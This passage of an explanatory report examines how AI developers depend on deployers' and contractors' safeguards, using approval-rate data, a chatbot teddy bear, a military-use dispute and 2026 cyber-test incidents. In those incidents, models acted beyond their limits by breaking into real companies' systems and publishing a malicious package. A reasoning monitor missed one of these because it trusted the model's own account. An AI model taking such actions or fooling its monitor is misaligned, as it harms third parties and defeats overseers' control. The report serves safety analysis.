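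The results also suggest that the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands. The check missed 116 commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught six. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so programmers doing real work may be more careful. But even if those programmers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

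A safeguard can be turned on in most sessions and still stop few dangerous commands. On these figures, human approval would stop about 10% of dangerous commands if they were equally common in all sessions and the three-quarters of sessions that start with approval requests turned on kept them on. A developer that counted only the sessions with requests turned on would think 75% of sessions were protected.

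On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though Enterprise customers still had to choose it. The company had measured a safeguard that it had left to users, found it weak and added its own. It could do this because it makes both the model and the product. If a medical-notes firm added an approval button to its software, the model's developer would probably never learn how often doctors pressed it without reading what they were approving.

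### Why survey answers flatter

Surveys can reach many more companies than experiments, but they often cover AI use rather than safeguards. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. That suggests there are many potential deployers, but it doesn't show how many have working filters or human checks.

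A survey about deployers' safeguards would probably make deployers look safer than they are. The person who answers may know the company's policy but not what its staff do, and may want the company to look responsible. Companies with nobody in charge of AI safety may be less likely to reply.

Honest survey answers can also mislead. A manager whose programmers approve every command could truthfully report that a person reviews the agent's actions, even if those programmers did no better than Anthropic's testers.

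It would be better to ask the company when it last tested the safeguard, how many errors it planted and how many of those its staff caught. A company that had never run such a test would find it harder to give a flattering answer without lying.

### Who thinks safety is whose job

Interviews can reveal why a safeguard is missing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises work by Widder and Nafus (2023), who interviewed engineers and described AI as a modular supply chain. In such a chain, people may take responsibility only for the components they control and ignore harm that arises elsewhere.

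*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found a similar attitude among people building AI systems. They wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users. They generally thought of their own responsibility in terms of finances, customers and the law, although one respondent working on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. Companies now build and sell AI very differently, so the study is better evidence that this attitude existed in 2019 than of how common it is today.

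These interviews partly support the claim that developers and deployers each expect the other to act. They show people leaving safety to somebody further along the chain, but an engineer who never thinks about the hospital isn't relying on its precautions. The patient may be equally unsafe either way, but the remedies differ. Better information about hospitals could correct a false expectation, whereas an engineer with no expectation first needs a reason to ask what hospitals do.

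Evidence that deployers rely on developers is more indirect. Staufer and colleagues found that most chat agents rely on the underlying model's documentation instead of having their own. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), companies that can't see how a supplier trained its model often assess it by its observed performance and documented behaviour. If a deployer treats a developer's tests of the model as proof that its own product is safe, it is relying on the developer, perhaps without having decided to. However, some deployers may run their own tests and not publish them.

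A risk can also go unaddressed when neither the developer nor the deployer is wrong about what the other will do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that companies in the supply chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and may not recognise a risk that they have created. Other risks appear only when one company's technology interacts with another's. For example, a developer might know that its model makes more mistakes with long documents, while a deployer knows that its software joins a patient's notes into one long document. Each would need the other's information to see the danger.

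*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that poor record-keeping across the chain makes it hard to find where a failure began, so each company can plausibly blame another. Both papers rely on argument and don't measure how often this happens.

A stronger test would give a developer and its own deployers the same list of safeguards and ask each party who is responsible for each one. The claim would be right wherever the developer and a deployer named each other, and the developer would also learn which safeguards were missing.

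### What the figures imply for coverage

In the earlier worked example, the developer should pay for its own safeguard once coverage falls below about 66%. The agent index can't show whether a developer's coverage is above or below that level. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails, and another seven came with guardrails that customers could choose to set up. If the other 14 all had working guardrails, the share of agents with protection could be anywhere from 47%, if none of these 16 had them, to 100%, if all 16 did.

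Even an exact share of agents with guardrails would not give the developer the coverage figure it needs, because some agents have far more users than others and people who intend harm may prefer agents without guardrails. If the nine agents with no documented guardrails actually had none and attracted half of all harmful attempts, coverage would be at most 50%, even though 70% of the agents had guardrails.

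A developer of a hosted model can do better by testing its own customers. With their permission, it could send harmful test requests through their products and count how many meet a working filter. Suppose 90% do, and these customers receive 60% of all harmful attempts. The other 40% go through cloud hosts and other channels that the developer can't observe, so the 60% would itself be partly a guess. Even if that figure is right, overall coverage could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and the developer still wouldn't know whether it is above 66%.

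How much a developer can learn about deployers' safeguards depends mainly on how it supplies the model. It can measure safeguards in its own products, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. It can test the business customers it serves directly, if they agree. When it sells through a cloud host, it needs data from the host or the deployers, and IBM and Writer report that they lack such data. For a model that anyone can download, internet scans find some of the publicly reachable computers running it but not the private ones, where a person planning serious harm is more likely to work. A developer that releases weights has no sound way to estimate how many such people face a deployer's safeguards, and it is safest to assume that almost none do.

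## Reported cases of failed or disputed deployer safeguards

Scans and surveys can find missing safeguards, but they rarely show what a developer expected a particular company to do, or how the developer reacted when that company fell short. Company statements and news reports give more of this detail about a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, and a security test in which one of Meta's models hacked another company.

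### A talking teddy bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 report for the American consumer group PIRG, warned that toys with built-in chatbots can have disturbing conversations. PIRG examined four AI toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Combs (2025) reported that Kumma had very few guardrails. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it also told PIRG's testers where to find knives and pills.

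According to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy on undisclosed terms a day after the report came out. PIRG told its supporters that FoloToy had stopped selling all its AI toys. FoloToy then carried out an internal safety audit and changed the bear, Kumma, which was on sale again by December.

OpenAI had rules that covered FoloToy's toy. Its spokesperson told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that it suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. A representative also told Ars Technica that companies using its technology in children's products must get parental consent and obey child protection, safety and privacy laws. These rules entitled OpenAI to expect a safer toy, but parental consent doesn't make a conversation about matches safer. OpenAI acted only after PIRG published its results,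 which suggests that OpenAI's own checks had not found the problem.

The failure was easy to foresee, because children use toys and OpenAI had built its models for a much wider public. It was also fairly easy to detect, since PIRG's testers could talk to the bear without access to FoloToy's software or OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had a further advantage because the toy sent requests to its model, and a request to speak as a teddy bear strongly suggests that a child is listening.

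A developer can look for such hints only if it knows which companies use its models. When Ars Technica asked about Alilo, another toy maker, OpenAI was still investigating whether the company was using its models. This may be because a toy maker can buy access through another firm.

Training the model to refuse could probably have prevented some of the conversations, but adults also ask how to light matches, and a sexual health clinic would have little use for a model that would not discuss sex. OpenAI could instead ask its customers whether they make products for children and apply stricter filters to those that do. The filters would need to check whole conversations, since one that drifts for ten minutes may contain no single message that looks alarming. This would barely burden other customers, though a toy maker could avoid the filters by lying about its product.

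Testing the toys would also be affordable for a large developer. If 500 of its customers make products for children and a tester needs one day for each, the work would take one person about two years. A developer that waits for consumer groups to test the toys saves the tester's salary, but it learns about a bad toy only after families have bought it.

Toy makers could clearly add safeguards. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that some toy companies had made their products more suitable for children than adult chatbots are, although their guardrails varied and could "break down entirely". The developer could have been right that toy makers generally add safeguards but wrong about FoloToy.

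Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could quickly cut off FoloToy's access, which gave FoloToy a strong reason to fix the bear. A toy maker that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept selling its toys.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

Anthropic and the US Defense Department spent months negotiating over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

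The negotiations broke down in the last week of February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to provide full access, TechRadar reported. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to comply by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei refused. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems.

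In a follow-up the next week, Anthropic wrote that no private company should take part in the military's operational decisions, and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. It was therefore relying on the Pentagon's rules and judgement for almost every other military use of Claude.

In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei argued that the technology was outpacing current law and that Congress should set formal limits. Anthropic's objection therefore differed from the usual worry that a deployer will ignore the rules. If Amodei is right, the department could obey every law and still use Claude in a way that Anthropic considers dangerous, so evidence that a deployer is law-abiding would give a developer little reassurance.

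The department also had a serious case. Elected politicians and the courts supervise the armed forces, and an unelected AI company's exceptions can give it a veto over actions that Congress has allowed. A disagreement about what counts as "fully autonomous" could also arise during an operation. The military knows far more than a developer about its missions, and much of that knowledge is secret, so it is often better able to decide what a particular use requires.

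OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic to rely on the Pentagon's own rules. Relying on a deployer's rules is easier to defend with the Pentagon than with FoloToy, because the Pentagon has lawyers, inspectors and a chain of command that can punish people who break its rules. But those institutions enforce whatever rules are current, and the department can rewrite some of its policies without asking a supplier. A developer that relies on those policies would be wise to specify which version it means and to keep the right to withdraw if the policy changes.

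A model-level safeguard would be a crude solution. A model that summarises a thousand messages can't easily determine whether they come from foreign soldiers or American citizens, or whether the summary will go to a court or into a secret file. Training it to refuse all such work would block much legitimate intelligence analysis. Training it to refuse to select targets would be simpler, but other software could break the task into steps that look harmless.

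This problem affects Anthropic's approach as well as the department's. A contract that forbids mass surveillance may discourage some uses, but a developer that can't see how the military uses its model still has to rely on the military to obey the contract.

Anthropic bore most of the cost of refusing to rely on the deployer, since it stood to lose its government business. How much harm the refusal prevented depends partly on Anthropic's competitors. If the Pentagon can get a similar model with fewer restrictions from another developer, one developer's refusal won't stop the surveillance or the weapons. The refusal may still do some good by delaying their use or drawing Congress's attention to it, though neither effect is easy to measure. Because the dispute was about what the military might do in future, it is not evidence of whether relying on the Pentagon would have failed.

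### Meta's model and the testing contractor

Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests developers' models for hacking ability before release. It gives a model a fictional company to attack inside a sealed-off computer system. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during one such test and exploited a weakness in a real company's service. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had alerted Meta to the breach. Irregular replied that Anthropic had already disclosed the same problem and that the model had not broken out of the test system.

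Meta was one of several developers affected. The table combines dates from Anthropic's statements, a senator's letter to Meta, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target during a test, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of three further Claude incidents takes place |
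| May | Google's Gemini gets into three real companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face, which prompts Anthropic to check its own tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents |
| 5 August | Meta reports its incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes new requirements for outside testers |
| September | Google confirms its incidents after the press asks about them |

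Meta expected Irregular to keep the model off the internet. Two days after the disclosure, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, asked Meta's chief executive whether the company had checked this. She also asked what standards Meta set for isolating such tests, whether its staff watched them in real time, and who could approve running a model with fewer safeguards. A developer that relies on someone else's precautions should be able to answer such questions before anything goes wrong.

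Anthropic has published far more than Meta about how the arrangement failed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude couldn't reach the fictional company, found the real one, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data.

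According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to anyone, but missed this one because the website was obscure. Irregular also argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. The two companies thus made different assumptions about the internet connection, and a written list of assumptions like those car-parts suppliers provide might have exposed the difference. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

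Configuration errors are among the most common failures in computing, so Meta and the other developers could have foreseen one even if they couldn't have predicted the clash of names. Catching the error during the test was harder. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make, and Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But checking before the test starts that a machine can't reach the internet doesn't require reading those logs.

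### Whether Meta's own safeguards would have helped

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude and may not apply to Muse Spark. Anthropic later replayed its three main incidents against safeguards that it had left out of the original tests. The filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two. Keeping the safeguards on would have prevented the harm, but Anthropic had left them out to measure what the models could do without them.

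Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the most worrying incident. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model had described everything as simulated. The monitor made the same mistake because it relied on the account of the model it was checking, which makes this a clear example of correlated failure.

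Better training helps but doesn't remove the problem. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases once it identified the companies as real. Anthropic's research model also stopped in the original incident, but it usually continued when the researchers reran it from earlier points, so a developer that saw only the first run would have overestimated the model's safety.

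Cheaper measures were available outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- keep tests off the internet by default, and verify this before each one
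- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins
- check that the task can be solved, because models look for other routes when it can't
- tell the model what it may attack, and phrase limits as instructions
- monitor the test in real time and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

These steps take staff time and cause delays, and Irregular usually has only two or three days to complete a round of tests. But they don't make the model less useful to anyone, and lost usefulness is the main objection to many trained refusals. Anthropic says it also follows these steps in its own tests.

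### What carries over from a contractor to a deployer

Irregular is an evaluator, so the comparison with deployers has limits. It had no customers using a finished product, it asked the models to attack something, and at least in Anthropic's case the developer had removed safeguards that deployers normally get. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how often a model would hack someone during an ordinary task such as summarising clinical notes.

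Meta's and Anthropic's reliance on Irregular is more relevant. Each left an essential precaution to another company, and Anthropic acknowledges that more careful checks on either side could have exposed the open connection. Both had more leverage than a developer usually has over a deployer. A developer chooses its evaluator and can make access to an unreleased model conditional on seeing the logs. But it may have thousands of deployers, who pay it for access and can move to a competitor if its demands annoy them. If developers did not verify an essential safeguard in a handful of contracts, it seems optimistic to assume they know which of their deployers' filters work.

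The case also shows how one supplier can cause correlated failures across an industry. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up that top AI labs trusted. Each lab may have been sensible to hire it, but because they shared a contractor, one mistake could affect several developers' models. Deployers that buy the same filter, or reach a model through the same cloud host, have a similar weakness.

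Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Meta learned of the problem from Irregular, and Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed something similar. A developer therefore can't infer much from a lack of complaints from its deployers or their users.

### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

News reports can't show how often deployers' safeguards fail, because they include neither the total number of failures nor the number of occasions on which a safeguard could have failed. Many failures go unreported. Nobody counts the successes, such as when a toy maker's filter stops a bad conversation or a contractor seals its test environment correctly, because there is nothing to report.

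Suppose newspapers report five failures of deployers' safeguards in a year. The table shows how much the true failure rate could vary with the number of deployers and the share of failures that become public. The figures for both are invented.

| Deployers | Share of failures reported | Actual failures | Deployers whose safeguards failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 10 | 2% |
| 500 | 5% | 100 | 20% |
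| 50,000 | 50% | 10 | 0.02% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 100 | 0.2% |

The same five stories are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. (The last column assumes that no deployer fails twice.)

PIRG's test does give a rate, since it singled out one of the four toys it examined for having very few guardrails. But even if PIRG had picked the four at random from all AI toys, the 95% confidence interval for the share with very few guardrails would run from under 1% to about 80%.

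Companies also decide what to disclose. The Irish Times reported that Google notified the three companies hacked by Gemini but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that Irregular's account didn't specify the total number of incidents. If companies mostly stay silent about harmless failures, published cases will make failures look rarer, and on average more serious, than they are.

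Even a well-publicised event can be hard to count. The OECD's AI incident monitor has two entries for the Meta hack, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats the altered systems as harm to property. News reports also link Irregular to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but Anthropic describes that breach as a different kind of event, in which the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so a researcher could list the same incidents under one cause or two.

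Anthropic also changed its explanation of its incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which appeared to believe that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A developer that accepted the July explanation would spend its money on supervising contractors, while the later one is a reason to spend more on training too.

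Anthropic's review comes closest to giving a real failure rate. The company first searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six weren't independent, since in four of them Claude attacked the same company in the same test. The search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

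Anthropic could do this because it had kept the transcripts, but Meta could not keep transcripts from downloaded copies of Llama. Reported cases are therefore likely to come disproportionately from hosted models, products that consumer groups can buy in a shop, and companies willing to search their own records. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it in private leaves much less evidence to report.
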